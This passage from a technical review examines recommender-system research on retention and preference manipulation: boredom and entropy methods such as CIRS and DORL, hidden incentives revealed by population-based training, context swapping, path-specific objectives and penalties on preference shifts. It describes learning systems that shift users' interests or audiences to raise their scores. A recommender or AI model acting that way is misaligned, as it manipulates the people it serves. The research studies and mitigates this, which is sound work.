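This rule is harsh, because a user who would happily watch two football clips in a row leaves at the second. But a recommender can satisfy it with very little variety. Alternating between cooking and football would keep every user until the session reached its maximum length.

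### What the boredom estimate added

In KuaiEnv, Gao and colleagues compared CIRS with DeepFM, three debiased versions of DeepFM (one with propensity weights), random recommendations, UCB, and an epsilon-greedy recommender that usually follows DeepFM but sometimes picks at random. They also tested CIRS without its boredom term. The results are averages over 100 sessions.

With a maximum of 100 rounds, CIRS eventually earned the highest total reward. After about 160 training epochs, it kept users for all 100 rounds with or without its boredom term, so the term was not necessary for long sessions. This is probably because practice sessions also ended on repetition, which would be enough to teach a long-horizon recommender to avoid it. CIRS moved ahead at around epoch 180, when its reward per round increased. UCB had the highest reward per round but the shortest sessions, because it settled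 on a few items after exploring.

The boredom term mattered more in VirtualTaobao, where sessions could last up to 50 rounds. Without it, training became unstable and performance got worse over time. When Gao and colleagues shortened the maximum there to 10 rounds and relaxed $d_Q$ to 1, the versions with and without the term performed about equally. In KuaiEnv, CIRS kept its advantage when they shortened the maximum to 30 rounds.

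Gao and colleagues also varied how easily users leave, by changing $d_Q$ in VirtualTaobao and $N$ in KuaiEnv. CIRS beat every other method when users were tolerant. Once either parameter reached 4, it did no better than the simpler methods, and at 5 it did worse than the prediction models it was trained on. They conclude that even modelling boredom can't help with extremely picky users.

In VirtualTaobao, part of this follows from geometry. Among any three items described by 27 numbers between 0 and 1, at least two are within $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ of each other. With a threshold of 5, the user therefore leaves by the third item whatever the recommender chooses. Even the main threshold of 3 is strict, because two items drawn uniformly at random are only about 2.1 apart on average. The rule is much less restrictive in KuaiEnv. With $N = 5$, a recommender needs six videos in a row with no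 tag shared between any two, which takes at most 24 of the 31 tags. CIRS failed there because it did not learn to satisfy the rule, and a later method did much better with a window of four.

### Cautious training and the Matthew effect

That later method addresses a cause of repetition in training. A recommender trained on a user model tends to exploit the model's mistakes, especially for items with little data. MOPO counters this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted reward. However, uncertainty is usually lowest for items that past recommenders showed often, so the penalty gives popular items even more exposure. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. When they increased the penalty on KuaiRec, reward per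 round rose, but so did the share of recommendations from the 12 most common categories, and sessions ended earlier.

Their method, DORL, keeps the uncertainty penalty $P_U$ and adds a second term $P_E$:

$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda_1 P_U + \lambda_2 P_E, \qquad P_E = H\bigl(\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\bigr) - \ln|A|.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of items, and $H$ is the entropy of what past recommenders showed next in situation $s$. Entropy is zero if the same item always came next and grows as the possibilities become more numerous and even. To estimate it, DORL finds every place in the logs where a user had just received the same few items, in any order, and counts what followed. If two videos followed equally often, the entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, and if fifty did, it is 3.91. (The implementation rescales these values to between 0 and 1.)

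Since $P_E$ is never positive, it penalises situations in which past recommenders showed little variety. It depends on what the user has already seen, not on the next item, so it doesn't directly favour one candidate over another. It affects recommendations through planning, since the recommender can avoid later penalties by choosing items that lead to situations where past recommenders showed more variety.

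The tests used KuaiRec and a second Kuaishou dataset, KuaiRand, in which the app had inserted random videos into ordinary feeds. Those random views cover about 0.6 per cent of user-video pairs, so a model has to predict users' reactions to the rest. In both environments, a session ends after 30 rounds, or earlier if a video has the same category as any of the previous four. The table shows the results on KuaiRec, averaged over 200 training epochs. The last column multiplies the reward per round by 30, as if nobody had left early.

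| Method | How it learns or chooses | Rounds | Reward per round | Total reward | Total if all stayed 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Adds a margin for uncertainty | 4.2 | 0.85 | 3.6 | 25.6 |
| SQN | Learns directly from logs | 5.1 | 0.91 | 4.7 | 27.4 |
| MOPO | Practises on a user model, penalises uncertainty | 12.8 | 0.89 | 11.4 | 26.8 |
| MBPO | Practises on a user model, no penalty | 15.6 | 0.77 | 12.0 | 23.1 |
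| IPS | Practises on a user model fitted with propensity weights | 16.7 | 0.77 | 12.8 | 23.0 |
| DORL | Like MOPO, with the entropy term | 26.7 | 0.77 | 20.5 | 23.0 |

DORL's total reward was 79 per cent higher than MOPO's and 70 per cent higher than MBPO's, entirely because users stayed longer. Its reward per round was the same as MBPO's and 14 per cent below MOPO's. If everyone had stayed for 30 rounds at these rates, DORL would have tied for last. This calculation favours the methods with short sessions, whose few recommendations are probably their best, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the rule for when users quit.

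On KuaiRand, MBPO already kept users for 25.3 rounds. DORL kept them for 27.6 and raised the total reward from 10.9 to 11.9, a difference of about one standard deviation. Propensity weighting earned only half of DORL's reward per round, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its high variance.

The weights chosen for DORL also depended on the environment. Gao and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100 and chose a $\lambda_2$ of 5 for KuaiRec but 0.05 for KuaiRand. They apparently tuned these weights in the same environments they used to report results, so the amount of variety was fitted to the simulated quitting rule. A platform would not know its own users' rule in advance.

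A further experiment varied the number of previous videos that count. When only the last one counted, other methods that practise on a user model beat DORL. When more than three counted, DORL beat everything else. Gao and colleagues call this robustness, but it also means that the entropy term pays only if users are intolerant enough. (They give the permitted number of repeats in this experiment as 10, which would make it impossible to trigger an exit with such short windows. They presumably meant zero, as in the main test.)

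### Later tests with the same rule and a softer one

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *DARLR*, repeated the comparison with the same quitting rule and added two datasets as a control, Coat (shopping) and Yahoo (music). *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) points out that item categories overlap less in these datasets, so repetition is easy to avoid. Every method kept users for all 30 rounds on both, and DORL's lead disappeared. On Coat, DORL earned 71.4 in total, compared with 73.7 for UCB and 73.9 for propensity weighting. On Yahoo, DORL earned 66.4 and UCB 66.8. UCB had lost its KuaiRec users after about four rounds, so the quitting rule accounted for most of its poor result there.

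Newer methods have improved on DORL mainly by choosing better items. DARLR refines its estimate of a user's reaction by averaging the predictions for similar users. ROLeR, an earlier method, does something similar once, before training. On KuaiRec, DARLR's total reward was 35.2 and ROLeR's was 33.2, compared with 20.5 for DORL, but their sessions were less than one round longer than DORL's. *Reward Balancing Revisited* also reports a higher total reward than DORL's, with little change in session length, for a method that uses a different user model and an additional penalty.

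Zhang and colleagues also trained a recommender on the true rewards, as an upper bound. It earned the highest total reward, 36.7, but users left after 23.6 rounds on average, about three rounds earlier than under DORL. Length of stay alone is therefore a poor measure of success, even in a simulator where repetition makes users leave, because better recommendations more than made up for the earlier exits.

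*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) uses a less severe rule. Its simulated users start with 20 rounds and lose one whenever two consecutive lists of six items share a category. Even if every list repeats a category from the one before, the session lasts 11 rounds, and one comparison method got exactly 11 in every KuaiRec run. In the paper's system, LERL, a language model chooses categories, aiming for variety, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses items within them.

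LERL had the longest sessions and the highest total reward on both datasets. On KuaiRec, its longer sessions made up for a lower reward per round. It kept users for 16.4 rounds and earned a total reward of 10.5, compared with 11.0 rounds and 8.8 for TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning method. LERL earned 0.64 per round and TD3 earned 0.80, so at those rates, if no users had left early, TD3 would have earned about 16 and LERL about 12.7. On KuaiRand, LERL's reward per round was nearly the same as the best competitor's (0.719 and 0.720), so its longer sessions did not visibly lower the quality of individual lists.

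*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) still uses a strict leave rule, simulating KuaiRand users with a leave threshold of zero for repeated tags and a window setting of ten. It cautions that its scores come from models of users rather than observed engagement.

The CIRS and DORL papers also omit much of the feedback loop. They test separate sessions with users whose underlying interests stay fixed, and they do not report what happens when the recommender is repeatedly retrained on those sessions. Repetition makes these users leave, whereas in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues it could strengthen users' interests.

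### Evidence from real users

Gao and colleagues based their quitting rules on a week of Kuaishou data from August 2020, covering 34 million views by 7,176 users. People watched a smaller share of a video and spent less time in its comments section when they had watched more videos with the same tag within an hour. Both measures were also lower when less time had passed since the last video with that tag.

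Gao and colleagues consider their hypothesis "empirically proved", but short viewing times could also cause the repeated exposure, because people who swipe past videos quickly fit more of them into an hour. Someone who watches 50 videos with the same tag in an hour can spend at most 72 seconds on each on average, even if they aren't bored.

The DORL study has better evidence because it measures whether people came back the next day. Gao and colleagues analysed a month of KuaiRand logs, with 322 million interactions by 27,285 users, and over a billion listening events from the music service Last.fm. They measured repetition by dividing each person's daily views by the number of different categories (or artists), and compared only people with similar numbers of views. In nearly all activity groups, people with more repetitive days were less likely to return. This rules out activity as the explanation,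 but people with narrow interests may both see more repetition and have less reason to return. Testing whether repetition itself drives people away would require an experiment that varies it at random.

Neither dataset supports the abrupt exits in the simulations. The Kuaishou data include 31,277 views at a count of 50 same-tag videos within an hour. Under the main KuaiEnv rule, a user would have left at the second same-tag video if it came right after the first.

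## Removing the incentive to change users: context swapping and path-specific objectives

CIRS and DORL plan over whole sessions, and a recommender with such a long horizon can have an incentive to change its users wherever their interests can change. Training a myopic recommender instead is an obvious precaution, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a common training method can defeat it. The paper also tested a remedy, which worked in simple cases but failed in a simulated news service.

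### Present, revealed and pursued

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. For a recommender, the change can affect who uses the service or what a given user picks. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory articles may lose its moderate readers, and its predictions then get more accurate because the remaining readers are easier to predict. Such shifts can also be desirable. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes how they drive, so the collisions it predicts don't happen.

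Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

On the news site, the incentive to lose unpredictable readers exists whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. It stays hidden from a myopic recommender because training never connects today's articles with next month's audience. Even when the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it if working out which articles drive readers away is too hard. A recommender that doesn't try to change its users may therefore just be too weak to exploit them, and a stronger version could behave differently.

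### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

The training method is population-based training (PBT), which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it ranks them, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly perturbs the copies' settings. Each learner's training is the inner loop, and the ranking and copying form the outer loop.

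Suppose two myopic recommenders would predict the same users equally well, but one happens to have shown its own users mostly thrillers, which has made them easier to predict. It now scores 62 per cent and the other scores 60, so population-based training (PBT) copies it. PBT has selected the recommender that changed its users, even though neither recommender has learned to plan ahead.

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue an incentive if it is revealed. In the supervised test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step. Such a prediction raises the expected squared error on the second number by at least 0.25 and lowers the next step's error on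 the first by that number's usual variance. If that variance exceeds 0.25, this reduces total error over time, but a model that minimises only its current error should never do it.

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0.5 |
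| Defect | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that defects with probability $p$ averages $-p/2$ per step, so constant cooperation is best in the long run. But cooperation corresponds to a recommender that accepts fewer clicks today in return for more compliant users tomorrow, and it counts as failure here because the designers have asked for immediate reward only.

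Without PBT, the baseline learners almost always passed both tests. With PBT, they often failed, especially in large populations (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with short intervals between rounds of copying.

Failure occurred even at $T=1$, when PBT selects on the reward from a single step. The paper's appendix explains this with an example of five cooperating learners that have no inner loop. If one starts to defect, it earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it over one of them. The copy earns 0.5 on its first move, but by then the original earns −0.5. One step later both earn −0.5, the three cooperators still earn 0, and PBT starts replacing the defectors. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps as a repeating cycle, but under the rewards in the table, defection dies out within a few more steps. A learner's reward at each step partly reflects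 what it did before, so selecting on that reward also selects for past cooperation.

Two control experiments separated this correlation from the effect of a longer time horizon. In the first, an outer loop that maximised the summed reward over $T$ steps replaced PBT, and learners cooperated only if $T$ was greater than 1. The second used Q-learning, which estimates each action's value from the rewards it has brought, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. If cooperation and defection had preceded each move equally often, the estimates would be −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. But a learner that mostly repeats its last move often gets 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting, so its estimates for the two actions can be equal. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time.

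The Q-learning result appeared only when the learner started with cooperation as its previous move and an artificial memory of a bad defection. Otherwise, it always came to defect. The PBT result is more worrying for recommenders because it needed no special start.

### Rotating the learners

Context swapping prevents a learner from collecting the later benefit of changing its environment. Krueger and colleagues make $N$ copies of the environment and put one learner in each. At every step, each learner observes its copy, acts, receives a reward and moves to another copy in a fixed rotation. If $N$ is larger than $T$, the number of steps between comparisons of the learners by population-based training (PBT), no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

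Suppose three recommenders serve three towns. On Monday, recommender A gives up some clicks in the first town to make readers there more predictable. On Tuesday, recommender B serves that town and gets the resulting extra clicks. PBT ranks the recommenders against one another, so A is worse off both because its own score falls and because B's rises.

In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten with $T=1$, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Swapping also kept every Q-learning run from settling on cooperation.

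*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a later post by one of the team, discusses giving the dilemma to language models. But the test was designed for learning algorithms, and it is unclear how to tell a trained model what its goal is. A language model might also cooperate only because it imitates people who plan ahead.

### The news simulator

The news simulator has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step it draws one reader, whose type is $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{g_x}$. The number $g_x$ is that type's loyalty to the service. The recommender, a small neural network that knows the reader's type, puts an article of type $\hat y$ at the top. The reader then picks an article of type $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{W_{x,y}}$, where $W_{x,y}$ is her type's interest in it. Loyalty and interest change according to the article at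 the top:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + \alpha_2,$$

after which the simulator rescales the type's ten interests to a vector of length 1. The main runs used $\alpha_1 = 0.03$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.003$. Readers who see something they like become a larger share of the audience, and readers become more interested in whatever they see. A type that starts out equally interested in all ten topics has an interest of 0.32 in each, and it takes about 380 displays of one topic to raise that interest to 0.9.

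These printed equations can't be exactly what Krueger and colleagues ran. With interests of length 1, even the most single-minded reader would pick her favourite topic only about 24 per cent of the time, yet the paper reports accuracies above 60 per cent. The code presumably makes choices depend more strongly on interests than the equations do.

Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without PBT, and repeated this 20 times. PBT compared the recommenders every ten steps by how accurately they predicted the readers' picks. With PBT, the recommenders' accuracy improved sooner, but the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the audience.

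A recommender that predicts well shows readers their favourite topics more often, which would increase the shift even without the incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with PBT had shifted their readers more when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was low. This supports the idea that only strong learners exploit the incentive, but the comparison pools all time steps. A recommender that becomes accurate early and stays accurate contributes many observations from late in the run, when readers have had more time to change.

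### Why swapping failed there

Combined with PBT, context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readers shifted. Without PBT, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this simulator because the 20 copies start with the same readers but diverge as different recommendations change those readers in different ways. If one type of reader has come to prefer sport in 12 copies and politics in eight, a recommender that rotates through all 20 and is given only the reader's type can pick the favourite at most 60 per cent of the time.

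Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulator with 100 random seeds and ten recommendations per step. At first, swapping slowed learning and readers' interests drifted less, but the swapped recommenders later became more accurate than the others and their readers' interests drifted more. The early slowdown fits the explanation above, but if that were the whole problem, the swapped recommenders should have stayed less accurate for as long as the copies differed. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the later change to regularisation, because a model trained on varied audiences is less likely to fit the quirks of one.

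They also point out that swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because every learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced. Because the copies diverge, a recommender's score also doesn't measure how well its choice would have worked for the same readers if their tastes hadn't changed.

Another difference between the tests probably matters more. In the unit tests, changing the environment lowers the immediate reward, so a myopic learner has no reason to do it. In the news simulator, showing a reader her favourite topic is the best immediate choice and also strengthens her interest in it. An appendix to the 2020 paper calls incentives "compatible" when the best myopic behaviour is also the best long-term behaviour, and the news simulator comes close to that case. Even if swapping worked perfectly, the recommender would still show people more of what they like,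 which is enough to narrow their interests in this simulator.

### Leaving out gains that come through preferences

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive from the objective itself. They start from a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the recommender's decision, its reward and the other relevant variables, and arrows showing which influence which. According to *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a decision-maker can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward.

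For the film service, one chain runs from the list to the subscriber's click. Another runs from the list to her tastes, and from there to her later clicks. The path-specific objective counts the first chain and leaves out the second. If $a$ is a recommendation and $Z_a$ the preferences that would follow from it, an ordinary long-horizon recommender maximises the expected value of $U(a, Z_a)$. The path-specific version maximises the expected value of

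$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how her preferences would have developed after a default recommendation $\bar a$. Her real preferences still change in response to $a$, but the recommender gets no credit for that.

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives a numerical example. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a visitor leaves if she doesn't click on one. She clicks on each cat post with 50 per cent probability. She clicks on the first panda post with 40 per cent probability, and if she does, she clicks on every later one. Five cat posts bring an expected $0.5+0.5^2+\dots+0.5^5 = 0.97$ clicks and five panda posts bring $5\times0.4 = 2$, so a long-horizon recommender picks pandas. If the objective instead scores posts as if her interest in pandas stayed at its starting level, the panda posts count for $0.4+0.4^2+\dots+0.4^5 = 0.66$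 expected clicks. The recommender then picks cats and gives up about half of the clicks.

### What the designer has to know

To compute this objective, a designer needs a causal graph that separates preferences from everything else, a way to observe or infer those preferences, and an estimate of how they would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get that estimate.

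| Baseline | Preferences used to score a recommendation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those that a trusted recommender would have produced | A simulator good enough to run that recommender |
| State | Those that follow from a simple rule of normal change | Knowledge of how preferences usually develop |
| Fixed | The present ones, unchanged | A record of present preferences, and little natural change |

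Whichever baseline the designer chooses, it must not depend on the recommendation under evaluation, or the incentive returns.

Experiments on users generally can't provide the missing estimate more than one step ahead. A good recommendation may make the subscriber more loyal, and her loyalty may lead both to more clicks and to more films that change her tastes. The objective should count the first effect and ignore the second, but no experiment can give the same person the added loyalty without its effect on her tastes. A simulator can do this if its model of the user is right.

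For single decisions, Carey and colleagues suggested predicting clicks with a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on data from users who have each seen a single post. The commenter who proposed the panda example objected that posts are not independent in practice and that one post per user provides little data. Real platforms also pool clicks from many users over time, which makes it hard to separate users' original interests from those that earlier recommendations have shaped.

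### Two tests of the objective

The first test is a small game in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it and the agent would have to push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent that scores its plans as if the person stayed on the short route takes the long one.

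When Farquhar and colleagues made this agent choose a random action 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. So the agent uses an opportunity that arises, though it doesn't try to create one. A recommender with the same objective would serve more thrillers to a subscriber who had come to like them, even if its own earlier recommendations had caused the change.

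The second test reruns the news simulator with readers' interests, but not their loyalty, treated as off limits. The recommenders still learned from clicks as usual, and the only change was to the score PBT used to choose which ones to copy. For that score, the fixed baseline used readers' interests at the start of the run. The policy baseline used the interests that random recommendations would have produced, and the state baseline used interests in which each reader's favourite topic gained slightly at every step.

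All three versions reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy remained comparable, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. This is better evidence that PBT had been exploiting an incentive than the earlier comparison at equal accuracy, because removing the incentive slowed the drift.

Loyalty changed as much as before. Farquhar and colleagues intended this, because they consider it legitimate to win loyal readers with good service. But a service can also improve its score by letting unpredictable readers become a smaller part of its audience, one of the harms that Krueger and colleagues set out to study. The tested objective does not remove that incentive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to protect is a complicated ethical choice.

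### Shifts without an incentive

Interests still drifted under every version of the objective, and even when the recommender picked topics at random, because the simulated readers grow fonder of whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that "removing control incentives does not guarantee safety in an unstable environment". They call a variable *stable* if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these preferences already withstand influence from many directions, but they do not test this, and they note that stability seems hard to prove.

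A small change to the panda example would make the protection fail. If the visitor had a 60 per cent chance of clicking on the first panda post instead of 40, five panda posts would be worth 1.38 clicks even with her interest held at its starting level, compared with 0.97 for cats. The recommender would show her pandas because she already preferred them, and she would become a devoted panda reader despite the protection.

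Krueger and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in 2020, noting that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which can still occur incidentally. They see this as an advantage in many cases, because a recommender with an incentive to *preserve* preferences might stop people from changing their minds after reading a good argument.

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the remaining influence can be systematic. In their example, a mobile game picks an opponent for a new player. If she loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword, she learns how the game works and comes to overrate the sword. The designers can score the choice of opponent as if her ranking of the swords had not changed. This works if her ranking and her knowledge of the game are independent, but if they are correlated, the system can end up choosing much the same opponents as it would if it were manipulating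 her ranking. Something similar could happen on the film service. The first film of a thriller series makes the subscriber want to know how the story continues, which counts as legitimate engagement, but it also strengthens her taste for thrillers. A recommender that ignores the change in her taste may still recommend the series because she will want to follow the story.

In the comments, Carey and colleagues agreed that a system can still influence a variable it has no incentive to control. They renamed their concept an "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger went beyond side effects, since the system could learn to act as if manipulation were its purpose. How often this would happen in a recommender depends on how closely the protected preferences track what the objective still counts, and neither experiment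 varied that.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) raises a different objection. People have preferences about their own preferences, and some people welcome the changes that content causes. Someone might want a service to help her learn to enjoy opera, but a path-specific objective gives the service no credit for cultivating that taste, just as it gives none for cultivating a taste she would regret. The paper objects on the same grounds to the penalties on preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues propose, although those penalties do at least apply to unintended shifts.

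## Penalising preference shifts against a safe baseline

Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty on preference shifts also covers changes that the recommender has no incentive to cause. Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders to maximise engagement minus a penalty for departing from a safe shift, a course of preference change that the designer trusts. To compute the penalty, a platform has to know its users' preferences and how these would develop under a recommender it has never deployed, neither of which is recorded in its logs.

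### Inferring preferences from choices

Carroll and colleagues infer preferences from choices by assuming that the choice model is known. They train a transformer, a neural network for sequences, on logged histories. At each step, the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to predict the probability that the user will choose each item. Training adjusts the network to fit these predictions to the choices users made, so it requires no examples of true preferences.

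Without an assumed choice model, too many explanations would fit the log. If a user picks thrillers 60 per cent of the time from slates that are half thrillers and half documentaries, she may like thrillers a little and choose carefully, or like them a lot and choose carelessly. Even under a correct choice model, different beliefs about her preferences may predict the same choices. Carroll and colleagues report that this ambiguity caused no problem in their tests. They also point out that earlier simulations assumed more than a choice model, because they took the complete preference dynamics as given.

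To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program runs it to produce a slate, samples the user's choice from the network's prediction, adds the slate and the choice to the user's history, and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences at each future step.

The penalty also requires an estimate of what a user's preferences would be today if she had seen different recommendations from the start. This takes two more networks, one to infer her initial preferences from her later choices and one to predict how those preferences would have developed under another recommender. Counterfactual histories can't be observed, so the second network learns by reconstructing real histories from the estimated initial preferences.

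### The distance and the two baselines

Preferences $u_t$ and items $x_t$ are vectors, and the engagement from an item is their product. If a recommender $\pi$ leads to the preferences $u_t^\pi$ and the choices $x_t$, the distance from a safe shift is

$$D(u^\pi, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^\pi - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

A film that the subscriber values at 0.9 now, but would have valued at 0.5 under the safe shift, adds 0.4.

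The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, held constant. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, because people change their minds all the time and a recommender trained only to minimise the distance from $u_0$ would act against such changes. Their other baseline is the natural preference shift, which would ideally describe how a user's preferences develop when she can look through the whole catalogue and decide for herself what to watch. No data exist on this, so they use the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that the user would develop under a recommender that shows random items.

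The training objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t^\top u_t^\pi + \nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right].$$

The penalised recommender therefore maximises a weighted average of three judgements of the same items: the user's present judgement, her initial one, and the one she would have formed under random recommendations. The experiments weight all three equally, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$. If the two weights added up to more than 1, the recommender would gain by showing her things she currently dislikes. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the distance instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake.)

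### Tastes on a circle

In the simulator, items and preferences are directions, given as angles from 0° to 360°. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Items are spread evenly around the circle. Users' preferences start at around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. At each step, the recommender picks one of six broad mixes of items, and the user must choose an item from it.

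The incentive to shift users' preferences comes from the choice model. The parameter $\beta$, which determines how reliably users pick what they like, peaks at 1 for users at 80° and at 4 for users at 270°. Given an even mix of items, a user at 80° picks items worth 0.45 on average, and a user at 270° picks items worth 0.86. Moving a user from 80° to 270° therefore nearly doubles what the platform gains from her on the same feed.

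Users also move of their own accord, according to a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. They first form an expectation of future slates by cubing the shares in the present one, which exaggerates whatever is common. If a slate is 60 per cent thrillers and 40 per cent documentaries, the user expects about 77 per cent thrillers from then on. She then rates each candidate for her next preferences, $u_{t+1}$, by

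$$V(u_{t+1}) = \mathbb{E}\left[0.9\,x^\top u_t + 0.1\,x^\top u_{t+1}\right],$$

and is more likely to adopt candidates with a higher rating. As printed, the expected item $x$ comes straight from the future slates, so the first term is the same for every candidate and has no effect. Presumably $x$ is the item she would choose with the new preferences, in which case the first term holds her back from preferences that would lead to choices she now dislikes.

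Most users ended up in one small region of the circle under the unpenalised long-horizon recommender. Under random recommendations, they drifted towards the other peak, at 80°, presumably because it is much closer to 130°.

The training data consist of 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, with 2,500 set aside for validation. According to the appendix, every slate was chosen at random. In half of the histories, each slate was centred on a random direction. In the other half, 80 per cent of the slates were an even mix and the rest were centred on a random direction. These simulated logs don't have the selection problem that propensity weights address, which arises in real logs because the recommender responds to the user.

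### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues first trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users, computing the penalties from the true preference dynamics. They then repeated the training for long-horizon recommenders using only the learned model. The table shows how both groups performed with the true users, averaged over 1,000 histories. All standard errors are below 0.1.

| Recommender | Trained on | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Combined score |
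|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | True dynamics | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | True dynamics | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised myopic | True dynamics | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised long-horizon | True dynamics | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon | Learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Penalised long-horizon | Learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

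With true dynamics, the penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and lowered its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which most platforms funded by advertising would probably consider large.

The loss looks smaller when compared with a myopic recommender, whose engagement was 5.71. The penalised long-horizon recommender's engagement was 8 per cent lower than that. About four-fifths of the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is therefore the loss of the advantage from planning ahead, and in this simulator much of that advantage came from changing users' preferences. What users chose under the unpenalised long-horizon recommender was worth nothing by their initial preferences, so they probably lose little from the penalty, although it reduces the platform's income.

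With the learned model, engagement fell by only 14 per cent, from 6.40 to 5.48. Most of the improvement comes from a lower starting point, because the unpenalised recommender exploited the learned model less successfully than it had exploited the true users. Compared with the original 7.49, the loss is 27 per cent.

With the penalty, the myopic recommender's engagement rose from 5.71 to 6.20. A myopic recommender doesn't maximise total engagement, so changing its objective can move the total in either direction. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised version's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so a platform shouldn't count on the same gain elsewhere.

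### What the combined score leaves out

The combined score is the same sum that the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise, so a high score shows that training worked but not that the sum is a good measure of harm. The paper has plots in which preferences under the penalised long-horizon recommender look closer to both baselines. It doesn't report an independent number, such as how many degrees users moved or how the recommender scores against a baseline that wasn't used in training.

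A number of that kind would have been useful because $D$ measures movement poorly. Suppose a user has moved from 130° to 80° and picks an item at 105°. The item is 25° from both positions, so she values it at 0.91 before and after the move. The measured distance from her initial preferences is zero, although she has moved by 50°.

Subtracting the columns of the table gives a distance from initial preferences of 7.57 for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender and −0.93 for the penalised one. The negative distance means that the items users chose under the penalised recommender suited their initial preferences better than the preferences they had at the time. Their preferences had therefore changed, but the recommender kept serving the old ones. Whether this protected users or failed to adapt to them depends on why their preferences changed.

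Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulator so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they report no control run in which the peaks at 80° and 270° are equally high. Such a run would have shown how much the penalty reduces a recommender's performance when it has little to gain from shifting users' preferences.

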